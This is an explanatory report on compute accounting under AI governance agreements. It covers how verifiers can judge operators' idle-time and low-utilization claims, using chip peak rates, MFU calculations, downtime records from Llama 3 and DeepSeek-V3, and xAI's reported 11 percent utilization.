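# Idle capacity and low utilization claims for declared AI clusters

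## Idle and low-efficiency claims and the quantities behind them

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would limit how much computation a developer may use. Under such an agreement, the company or state that runs a cluster of AI chips (the operator) declares its chips and the work they did, and an outside party (the verifier) checks the declaration. The declared work is nearly always less than the chips could have done. The operator can explain the shortfall with an idle claim, that chips did no work for some of the period, or a low-efficiency claim, that chips were working but reached only a small part of their top speed. Such claims are often true, but an operator could also make them falsely to hide undeclared work.

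Suppose a verifier has counted 10,000 chips in a data center and knows from the manufacturer's figures how fast each one can calculate. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of a month gives the most the cluster could have computed in that month. If the operator's declared work comes to a third of this maximum, that is ordinary, because chips fail, wait for data and are held in reserve for customers, and even a busy chip rarely uses all its circuits. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reviewed a group of large clusters inside NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. Training jobs there averaged about 20 percent of top speed over two weeks, while the reviewers would consider 35 to 50 percent healthy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put the range across all kinds of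 AI work at below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

Subtracting a cluster's declared work from its capacity leaves an unexplained remainder. The subtraction cannot show whether that remainder comes from broken chips or from hidden work, such as a secret training run. Compute accounting compares the computation a cluster supplied with the amount its declared work explains. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator's task is to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. An operator cannot show this by arithmetic alone when two thirds of a large cluster's capacity is unexplained.

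### Operations, peak rates and number formats

An AI chip is a processor that multiplies large grids of numbers (matrices) very quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images. Engineers measure a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part, and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In training, a developer runs data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. In inference, a finished model answers requests. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so FLOP can measure both. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart consider large training runs hard to tell from other AI work at the chip level.

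A chip's peak rate is the product of its number of processing blocks, the operations each block can do per clock cycle, and the highest clock speed. For NVIDIA's H100, Pedersen and colleagues multiply 132 blocks by 4,096 operations by 1.83 billion cycles per second and get about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, which matches the published specification. This figure assumes that every block is busy on every cycle at top clock speed, which real jobs don't achieve. When the same researchers ran only one large 16-bit multiplication repeatedly on an H100, power and heat management held the clock to an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, which by itself limits the chip to about 74 percent of its peak.

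The peak also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number, and shorter numbers allow higher rates. Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain in *BFloat16* that the silicon area of a multiplier grows with the square of the length of the mantissa, the bits that carry a number's precision. A multiplier for Google's 16-bit format takes an eighth of the area of a 32-bit one, so more fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data moved between memory and processor.

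The effect has grown with newer chips. The table gives peak rates per chip in quadrillions (10^15) of FLOP/s. The H100 figures come from Pedersen and colleagues, and those for the newer Rubin chip come from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Number format | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (reduced-precision stand-in for 32-bit) | 0.49 | 2 |
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit, training | none | 35 |

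Installed capacity, the number of operations that all declared chips could perform in a period at their published peak rate, therefore depends on the number format. A Rubin chip that sustains 1.6 quadrillion FLOP/s on 16-bit work is running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak but less than 5 percent of its 4-bit peak. A verifier who compares that work with the 4-bit peak will find an enormous gap even if no chip is idle. Using the 16-bit peak instead would understate what the chip could do in a hidden 4-bit job, where its peak rate is almost nine times as high. NVIDIA also lists 50 quadrillion FLOP/s for 4-bit inference, but that is a "sparse" rate, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.

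Where one job mixes formats, Pedersen and colleagues weight the peaks by the operations done in each:

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i F_i / P_i}$$

Here $F_i$ is the number of operations in format $i$ and $P_i$ is the peak for that format. An H100 job that did half its operations in 16 bits and half in 8 bits would have an effective peak of about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s.

### From installed capacity to achieved throughput

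A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, and the term needs a qualifier. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million available chip-hours. If they run 85 percent of the time, they supply 6.12 million running chip-hours. Achieved throughput, the operations the chips actually performed, follows from

$$\text{achieved throughput} = N \times H \times r \times P \times u$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $H$ the hours in the period, $r$ the share of those hours in which the chips were running, $P$ the peak rate (here in FLOP per hour) and $u$ the utilization while running. Installed capacity is the same product without $r$ and $u$.

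If chips run 85 percent of the time at 40 percent utilization, a cluster whose operator is hiding nothing uses 34 percent of its installed capacity (0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34). For 10,000 H100s over 30 days, that is about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP out of an installed capacity of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format. Of the unused 66 percent, 15 percentage points come from hours when chips were not running and 51 from running chips that fell short of peak.

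A small misstatement of $u$ can hide more compute than its size suggests. Suppose the declared work ran at 50 percent utilization but the operator reported 40 percent. The work then needed only 68 percent of the available chip-hours rather than 85 percent, which leaves 17 percent free. A hidden job running in those hours at 50 percent utilization would perform about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the operator instead invented the whole 15 percent of downtime and ran the hidden job then, the job would perform slightly less, about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

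Utilization has two common definitions, which differ in whether they count work that chips repeat. Training alternates a forward pass, which runs data through the model, with a backward pass, which uses intermediate results from the forward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter. Storing all those results fills the chip's memory, so developers often discard some and have the chip recalculate them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates model FLOP, the operations that one forward and backward pass requires on any hardware, from hardware FLOP, the operations the chips actually perform. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is model FLOP divided by the operations the chips could have performed at peak in the same time, and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is hardware FLOP divided by the same quantity. Using HFU as $u$ in the identity gives achieved throughput,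 while using MFU gives a smaller figure that excludes the recalculation.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difference between MFU and HFU with an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because of heavy recomputation. If the MFU were 40 percent, the HFU would be 60 percent. The chips did perform the extra 5 × 10^24 operations, but the operator has no other workload to declare for them. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator might use such a gap to hide illicit computation.

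Recomputation can explain only a limited amount of low utilization, though. Pedersen and colleagues count a full repeat of the forward pass as raising the computation in a training step from three units to four, or by a third. They found a 256-chip run with a reported MFU of 26 percent; counting the repeated work brought it to 33 percent, close to the 34 percent that the chips' activity counters indicated. Padding adds a little more, since chips process matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill out the edges, but the average was only 2 to 3 percent for large, well-aligned matrices. A real operator who claimed Scher and Thiergart's ratio of 1.5 would have to explain more extra computation than one full repeat of the forward pass adds.

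MFU figures also depend on the operator's description of the model. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies tokens per second (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes) by the FLOP each token requires, then divides by the chips' peak FLOP per second. The formula uses no sensor readings. In one 288-chip job at NVIDIA, the training software miscounted the operations of an unusual model and reported an MFU of 54 percent, while hardware counters showed 26 percent utilization. That error was unintentional, but an operator could make the same error deliberately so that declared work appeared to fill chip time that had been used for something else.

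Utilization figures also differ in which hours they include in the denominator. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 percent for steady pretraining, but 18 percent averaged over all executed steps, because the job warmed up slowly after each restart. *ThunderSync* (2026), which covers training where models learn from their own attempts at tasks, divides by the full time of each update, including intervals when the training chips are waiting. Such a figure already includes some of the idle time. If an operator reports 34 percent utilization with downtime included and then deducts 15 percent for downtime again, the result is 29 percent, and about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would go uncounted in the example cluster.

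### Four explanations and their physical traces

A cluster's use can be low because some chips never had power, were down for repair, or had power but no work, or because the chips were working inefficiently. The first three causes lower $r$ in the identity, and the last lowers $u$. An operator's declaration may combine all four causes into one percentage, but they should look quite different to an inspector.

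An unconnected chip draws no power, so its rack's meter reads zero for the whole period. Its network ports carry no traffic, and it gives off no heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could confirm a shutdown from a site's power draw together with knowledge of its backup generators, and potentially with thermal imaging. A meter measures only the power that runs through it, so Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

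If a chip was repaired, its power draw should have stayed at working levels until the fault, dropped suddenly, and returned after some testing, and the operator should have a matching error log and work order. If technicians swapped the chip, its serial number will have changed too. During the outage, a broken chip may be indistinguishable from one that never had power, so most of the evidence comes from the days before and after. One failure can also halt a job that spans thousands of chips. The healthy chips then stay powered without work to do, and an honest operator would declare them as powered but idle, not broken.

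Chips that are powered on but idle draw a low, steady load that is well above zero. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an H100 at 72 watts with no program loaded and 122 watts with a program loaded but doing nothing, against a rated maximum of 700. For the newer B200, rated at 1,000 watts, the figures were 182 and 234. Idle power rises when a program opens the chip because the clock jumps to full speed and stays there. The amount of data in memory made no measurable difference in Vadari's tests, so idle power does not indicate which model, if any, the chip holds.

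Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, tracked the same execution-idle state in 756 GPUs at a university over 31 days. They counted a loaded chip as idle when its compute and memory activity stayed below 5 percent and its data links carried less than 1 gigabyte per second. In a separate test, power and clock speed were still high after 2,048 seconds without activity. The fleet consumed 41.6 percent of the energy it would have used at rated power, but many mixtures of idle and busy chips could produce that total, so finer records are needed to distinguish the states.

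Inefficient work can draw a lot of power. Baker and colleagues note that part of a chip's electricity goes to moving data and part leaks away whatever the chip is doing. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* reports that when memory speed limits the work, a chip can register as busy while its MFU falls. Inference is prone to this because generating text one token at a time depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Such work should show power well above idle, heavy traffic to memory or between chips, and low readings from the counters on the matrix-multiplying circuits. The inefficiency often has a cause that can be found. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics job on 256 H100s in which a forgotten debugging setting made the software check every exchange between chips through slower, ordinary processors. Removing the setting raised utilization two and a half times.

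Short pauses make it hard to distinguish having no work from working inefficiently. The median pause that Lei and colleagues recorded lasted 9 seconds, and 48 percent of the pauses followed heavy data transfer between a chip and its host computer. The same pause appears as a powered chip without work in per-second readings and as part of a job with low utilization in a daily average. Loaded chips in long jobs were idle for 23.8 percent of the time when every pause of at least one second was counted, and for 15.6 percent when the minimum was ten seconds. The operator and verifier would have to agree on the shortest pause that counts as idle, or the declaration could count the same seconds twice, once as idle time and once as low utilization.

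## Efficiency and downtime in two documented training runs, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

A low-efficiency claim is easier to judge by comparison with a run whose developer has published its size, speed and failures. Meta did this for Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100 chips. MFU was 43 percent of the 16-bit peak with 8,192 chips and 41 percent after Meta doubled the number of chips. It fell to 38 percent in a late stage that used texts of 131,072 tokens instead of 8,192. Meta had tuned its software for this job and had strong reasons to finish quickly, yet about 60 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity went unused while they were running.

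Meta's cluster had 24,576 chips in eight groups of 3,072, and the Llama 3 job used at most two thirds of them. Meta reports that the job made useful progress for a little over 90 percent of the time. Multiplying these two shares by the job's 41 percent compute utilization (0.67 × 0.90 × 0.41) gives about 25 percent of the cluster's installed capacity. A verifier who compared that capacity with this run alone would still have to explain the other three quarters, and a declaration would need a separate entry for the remaining 8,192 chips.

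### What stopped the Llama 3 run

Over 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or about one every 2.8 hours. It planned 47 of them, either for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change settings or data. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance on host computers 32. Meta attributes about 78 percent of the 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automated systems handled the rest.

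Even in this careful record, Meta's table wrongly lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions. The table's counts add up to 419, and 148 is 35.3 percent of that. Correcting this raises the share of all GPU-related faults from 58.7 to 64 percent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, repeats the 30.1 percent figure. An honest operator's declaration could easily contain a mistake of this size, so a verifier would want the event log as well as the summary.

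The figure of more than 90 percent is effective training time, which is the time spent on useful training divided by elapsed time. Meta therefore lost fewer than 130 of 1,296 hours, an average of under 17 minutes per interruption. In chip-hours, it lost at most 2.1 million of the 21.2 million available.

### Where the unused capacity goes

Much of the inefficiency arises because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. The chips must also store the latest adjustment to each parameter, a running record of past adjustments, and the intermediate results of the forward pass. Developers therefore spread the model over many chips, which must exchange results and wait for each other. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), MFU depends heavily on how the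 developer divides the work.

Dividing the work among chips makes each chip's matrices smaller. In a small matrix multiplication, a chip uses each number it fetches from memory fewer times than in a large one, so it spends more of its time waiting for data. For this reason, the Meta engineers Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) recommend more memory bandwidth in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*. More memory capacity would help too. In their trials on about 2,000 chips, splitting each layer of the model over four chips instead of eight used more memory per chip but made training about 10 percent faster.

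Meta also placed different layers on different groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line. The last station has nothing to do while the line fills, and the first has nothing to do while it empties. Engineers call these gaps pipeline bubbles. Chu and colleagues give the ratio of bubble time to computing time as

$$\text{bubble ratio} = \frac{p-1}{m \times v}$$

where $p$ is the number of stations, $m$ the number of small batches that pass down the line in each training step, and $v$ the number of separate pieces of the model at each station. With 16 stations, 16 batches and eight pieces, the ratio is 15/128, or 12 percent. Chu and colleagues report 12 percent when there are as many batches as stations and 5 percent when there are twice as many. This is why the MFU slipped from 43 to 41 percent on the larger number of chips. Meta kept the total amount of text per step constant, so doubling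 the chips halved the number of batches on each line. An operator who blames pipeline bubbles for low efficiency can state all three numbers, and a verifier can check the result with a pocket calculator.

Chips on one job synchronize many times in every step, so they all have to wait for the slowest one. When Chu and colleagues profiled the long-text stage on about 8,000 chips, one type of communication held up the computation for 7.64 percent of the time. Nearly two thirds of that delay came from waiting for the slowest chip in a group. Some chips had received harder batches of documents than others, and the slowest spent 44 percent longer computing than the fastest. Meta also saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day because midday heat lowered the chips' clock speeds.

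These published losses explain only part of the gap. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which describes a much smaller training job, takes 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80 percent of the published peak, as the most an H100 can achieve in practice on 16-bit matrix multiplication. A bubble ratio of 12 percent lowers that limit to about 72 percent of peak. Llama 3 reached 41 percent, so communication, memory delays and uneven work must have removed more than two fifths of that 72 percent. Meta's engineers could probably break this loss down from their own traces. A verifier without those traces would have to accept a large loss without a breakdown of its causes, even from an honest operator.

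### Recomputing the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to calculate the MFU. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules.

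Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The calculation is then

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12}}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3600 \times P}$$

where $P$ is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s. The top line comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing it by the running time in seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 35 percent of the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. But DeepSeek did most of its large matrix multiplications in 8-bit format, where the peak is twice as high, and against that peak the MFU is 17 percent.

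DeepSeek's own figures are higher. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an MFU of either 39 or 44 percent against the 16-bit peak. These figures are higher because they include attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. The rule of six operations per parameter leaves it out. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule, and using their count in the formula yields 39 percent. The 44 percent figure also includes comparisons between a token and later tokens, which the model doesn't need.

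| Operations counted | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| With the attention the model needs | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| With the full attention grid | 432 | 44% | 22% |

An operator could therefore honestly declare anything from 17 to 44 percent for the same chips doing the same work. A utilization claim can't be interpreted unless the operator names the number format and the operations counted. The choice of format can even change the figure during a run. Pedersen and colleagues followed a mixed-format job on 6,144 chips for 711 hours, weighting the peak by the formats in use. When the weighted peak fell, the reported MFU rose, although the job's throughput stayed roughly constant.

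DeepSeek's chip-hour total appears to have been calculated rather than measured. The company reports using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly the 2.664 million it declared for pre-training. Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, at which 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours. The total therefore seems to leave no time for failures or restarts. DeepSeek does report that training was "remarkably stable" and that it never had to roll back to an earlier state, but hardware also fails during stable runs. If the job had made progress only 95 percent of the time, it would have occupied the chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would still fit the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months. Under an agreement, a verifier would have to ask whether declared chip-hours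 came from a scheduler's log or were calculated.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek priced all of V3's training at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It said this excluded earlier research and trial runs. The low figure started an argument about how many chips the company had, which no outside inspector had counted. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought many were weaker versions made for the Chinese market.

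The declared 2,048 chips and an inventory of 50,000 can both be true, since one describes a single run and the other a whole company. Zhao and colleagues write that "just over two thousand GPUs were ultimately deployed" because of policy and regulatory constraints, but they are describing one network, which DeepSeek had designed to hold up to 16,384. A stock of 50,000 chips would supply 438 million available chip-hours in a year, and all the declared training of V3 took 2.788 million, or 0.6 percent of that. Even if the outside estimates were right, they did not show that DeepSeek had misreported the run, because an accurate account of one run reveals little about the rest of a company's computing.

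The MFU calculation can test the declared run, but mostly for whether it declares too few chip-hours. If DeepSeek had declared only 1 million chip-hours, the chips would have averaged 913 trillion FLOP/s, which is 92 percent of the 16-bit peak and above the practical limit in *Deep Ignorance*. A verifier could rule that out for 16-bit work, but not for 8-bit work, because the same rate is 46 percent of the 8-bit peak.

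An operator who wanted to hide other work would overstate the chip-hours instead. If DeepSeek had declared 5 million chip-hours for the same run, the calculated MFU would have been 18 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is low but not much lower than some honest developers report. The false declaration would have freed 2.3 million chip-hours, nearly enough to pre-train a second V3. The calculation also depends on the number of tokens, which DeepSeek supplied.

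### Whether 30 to 50 percent is still typical

By a common rule of thumb, a large, well-run training job has an MFU of 30 to 50 percent. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both fall in that range when measured against the 16-bit peak. So does a short test by another group at Meta, reported in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The group trained a model of several trillion parameters on about 98,000 H100s at 450 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

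Some runs report higher utilization. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 percent on 128 H100s, which spend far less time waiting for communication than chips in a large cluster. But ByteDance's 2024 paper on its MegaScale training system reports 55 percent on about 12,000 chips, so an operator who claims that no large job can exceed 50 percent is wrong.

The lower end of the range has proved less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a steady utilization of 21 percent, measured against the 2,250 trillion FLOP/s peak of NVIDIA's newer B300. Each chip was therefore performing about 473 trillion model operations a second, less than a fifth more than Llama 3 got from an H100, although the B300's peak is more than twice as high.

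| Run | Chips | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run, 2025 | 128 H100 | 558 | 56% |
| Meta's short test, 2026 | about 98,000 H100 | 450 | 46% |
| Llama 3, shorter texts | 16,384 H100 | 400 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with attention | 2,048 H800 | 385 | 39% |
| Beam, steady pre-training | B300 | 473 | 21% |

Mixture-of-experts models also tend to have a lower MFU. In an ordinary (dense) model, adding parameters requires more chips but also more arithmetic per token, so communication takes a steady or shrinking share of the time. In a mixture-of-experts model, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* explains, memory needs grow with the total number of experts, while arithmetic grows only with the few that each token uses. V3 stores 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any token. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to overlap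 the resulting communication with computation, but it could still occupy up to 20 of the processing blocks on each chip (an H100 has 132). In Zhao and colleagues' timings, pipeline bubbles also took 2.06 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step.

Efficiency can also change substantially during a run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two long jobs whose engineers began with simple code and kept improving it. MFU rose to 1.25 times its starting value in the dense job and to 1.58 times in the mixture-of-experts job. A run that ended at 38 percent after the larger improvement would have begun at 24 percent. A low MFU in the first weeks is therefore credible, but the operator should be able to show the dates of the code changes and a jump in speed after each one. If MFU never improves during a months-long run, the verifier has reason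 to ask why.

Low MFU can also be a sensible choice. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts designs first by the operations their mathematics requires and then by the chip time they use. One design with fewer active parameters led for much of the run when compared by operations, but its efficiency on real chips changed the comparison. A developer who compared designs only by operations might choose one that kept the chips less busy, without intending to hide anything.

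Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, widens the range of utilization further. Zhao and colleagues identify generating these attempts as a critical bottleneck, and memory speed limits this step as it does other inference. For each new token, the chip must read the active parameters from memory, and it performs only about two operations per parameter. An H100 can read roughly 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, a chip generating a single attempt could perform about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3 percent of its 16-bit peak. Generating 64 attempts together lets the chip use each parameter 64 times per read and raises the limit to about 22 percent, before accounting for other delays. If a job spent half its chip time generating attempts at 10 percent utilization and half training at 40 percent, its average would be 25 percent. The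 *Beam* report notes that the training chips may also have to wait for finished attempts.

Well-tuned pre-training on H100-generation chips still reaches 30 to 50 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. That range is too high for some newer chips and for much reinforcement learning, and even DeepSeek-V3 would fall below it if measured against the 8-bit peak. A verifier who treated 30 percent as the minimum for an honest run would wrongly accuse Beam's developers. A better test would be to compare the declared job with runs of the same kind on the same chip, or to have the operator rerun a short part of it.

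### How much downtime failures can explain

Downtime depends on how often a job stops and how much time it loses at each stop. For a job that halts completely after every fault,

$$\text{share of time lost} = f \times S \times R$$

where $f$ is the number of interruptions per server per day, $S$ the number of servers and $R$ the time lost per interruption, in days. If $f$ and $R$ stay constant, a job on twice as many servers loses twice the share of its time.

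In newer records from Meta, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3 when planned stops are included. With eight chips to a server, that is about nine interruptions a day. The job still made progress 95 to 97 percent of the time, so each interruption stopped progress for roughly five to eight minutes on average. Faulty GPU processors, the largest cause of interruptions in the Llama 3 run, made up only 7 percent after Meta learned to isolate faulty chips. Faults in the devices that connect chips to their host computers rose from a negligible share to 18 percent. Because the causes changed this much within one company, a verifier could not assume that one company's list of causes would apply to another cluster.

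Failures are more frequent and recovery takes longer at about 100,000 chips. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a complete restart took up to ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size. If each recovery took ten minutes, the cluster would be training only 44 percent of the time.

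The 44 percent figure is calculated, not measured over a long run, and it depends heavily on the 18-minute interval between interruptions. The paper calls that interval an estimate in one place and production data in another. It implies 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate in the 32,000-chip job. At the lower rate, a 100,000-chip job would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and the same ten-minute restart would leave 80 percent of the time for training. The table applies both rates to jobs of different sizes and assumes ten minutes lost per interruption, which overstates the time lost by smaller jobs because they usually restart faster.

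| Chips in one job | Time lost at 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Time lost at 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 16,384 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| 32,768 | 6.5% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 56% |

Better software can reduce the downtime that comes with larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that a fault takes only one group out of the job. When they shut down one group in their test, the whole job stalled for about three minutes instead of ten. With a failure every 18 minutes, the job would stall for three minutes, run on 11 of its 12 groups for seven, and run normally for eight, for an effective time of 80 percent. At the lower failure rate, effective time would be about 93 percent. An operator that claims heavy losses on a very large cluster should therefore have to explain which recovery method it uses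 and why it has not adopted a better one.

ByteDance appears to have had similar losses on a smaller cluster. Wan and colleagues report up to 97 percent effective time over three months on 9,600 chips, and somewhat less for mixture-of-experts jobs, whose frequent code changes led to more restarts. Across 778,135 training jobs at the company, 17 percent of recorded incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Such restarts are legitimate downtime, and although the operator would have no broken part to show an inspector, it should have a new version of the code.

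A verifier should expect many short outages and a few that last far longer than the average. A job that hangs may write nothing to its logs for 30 or 60 minutes while its chips stay powered. Wan and colleagues describe one hang that took staff more than an hour and a half to diagnose, and a silently miscalculating chip that took more than eight hours of tests to find.

Operators also keep spare machines, which will look idle. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases. A job on 128 machines gets two spares and a job on 1,024 gets four, so the reserve falls from 1.6 to 0.4 percent as the job grows. Spares for failures therefore cannot explain a tenth of a large cluster being idle.

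Failure rates vary between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3 on 16,000. At the smaller job's failure rate per chip, the Llama 3 job would have failed every half hour, so its chips were about five times as reliable. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) fits a failure model to records from two of Meta's shared clusters and uses it to estimate effective training time for jobs of different sizes. A verifier could do the same with an operator's own past records instead of using another company's failure rate.

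Older runs lost much more time. Meta's OPT-175B, trained on 992 chips, took about 57 days, although its MFU implied about 25, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). An inexperienced operator might still lose half its time, but a claim to have lost that much would be less credible today from an operator that has trained several large models.

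Small uncertainties in efficiency and downtime can combine into a large uncertainty about how much hardware compute a training run consumed. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* calculates that compute by dividing the run's model FLOP by its MFU and by the share of time in which it makes progress. For Llama 3, an MFU of 43 percent and no downtime would mean 24.8 million H100 chip-hours, while an MFU of 38 percent and 10 percent downtime would mean 31.2 million. All of these MFU and downtime values are believable for an honest operator, yet the difference of 6.4 million chip-hours is more than twice what DeepSeek declared for pre-training V3.

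In the earlier example, the operator of a cluster of 10,000 H100s declared 15 percent downtime over 30 days. If the whole cluster ran one job with Llama 3's rate of interruptions per chip, it would stop about five times a day. Each stop would have to last 41 minutes to add up to 15 percent, while Meta lost fewer than 17 minutes per stop. If the operator recovered as quickly as Meta, failures and maintenance would explain about 6 percentage points of the downtime. The operator would need another reason for the remaining 9, such as gaps between jobs, which matter more when a verifier looks at a whole fleet. If that reason were false, the hidden time would come to about 640,000 chip-hours a month, enough to pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months.

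## Low utilization across xAI's chip fleet

Published utilization figures mostly come from a developer's best runs, and the rest of its chips usually do worse. In 2026 an unusually low figure leaked from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and had merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX that February. Business Insider first reported on an internal xAI memo about chip use. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been about 11 percent in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the memo's data. xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA chips.

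A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40 percent utilization, but called 11 percent appallingly low. The figure was more surprising because xAI had a reputation for setting up its chips the way NVIDIA recommends. According to Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, xAI's target was 50 percent, with no date attached. That looks very ambitious for a fleet, since Meta reached 46 percent in a short test on about 98,000 chips, and a fleet's average includes much messier work.

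### What the 11 percent covered

The reports don't specify whether the 11 percent figure covers one training run, all running jobs, or every chip xAI had. The Information mentions it alongside xAI's total of 500,000 chips, which suggests a fleet average. Wccftech puts the total at 550,000. But Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* applies the figure only to Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center, which holds about 220,000 chips in Memphis.

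If the 11 percent MFU came from one run, a verifier would learn that the run was inefficient but nothing about the chips outside it. If it was the average of all running jobs, any idle chips would bring the fleet's utilization below 11 percent. If chips were idle 15 percent of the time, for example, the fleet would have used 9.4 percent of its capacity.

If the figure covered every chip and every hour, many combinations of idleness and inefficiency could produce it. Over 30 days, 500,000 chips supply 360 million chip-hours. If xAI's chips reached 40 percent utilization while running, they would have run only 27.5 percent of the time, leaving 261 million chip-hours idle. If they ran 85 percent of the time, they would have averaged 13 percent utilization while running, and 54 million chip-hours would have been idle. An inspector with access to power meters could probably tell these cases apart.

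Even a company's own fleet average may leave out most of the fleet. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed NVIDIA's clusters, only about 20 percent of the workloads, measured in chip-hours, had software that reported MFU. If xAI collected its figures the same way, the 11 percent could describe a minority of its chips. A verifier would need the list of jobs behind an average before using it in compute accounting.

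Wccftech contrasts xAI's 11 percent with 43 percent for Meta and 46 percent for Google. The Meta figure matches the one for Llama 3 on 8,192 chips, and the Google figure matches the one Google published for PaLM in 2022. Both appear to describe single runs, so they are a poor standard for a fleet. NVIDIA's average of about 20 percent across its clusters is a fairer comparison, although it covered only training. By that standard, xAI's utilization was still bad, at roughly half of NVIDIA's, but much less unusual.

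### Why a fleet scores below its best run

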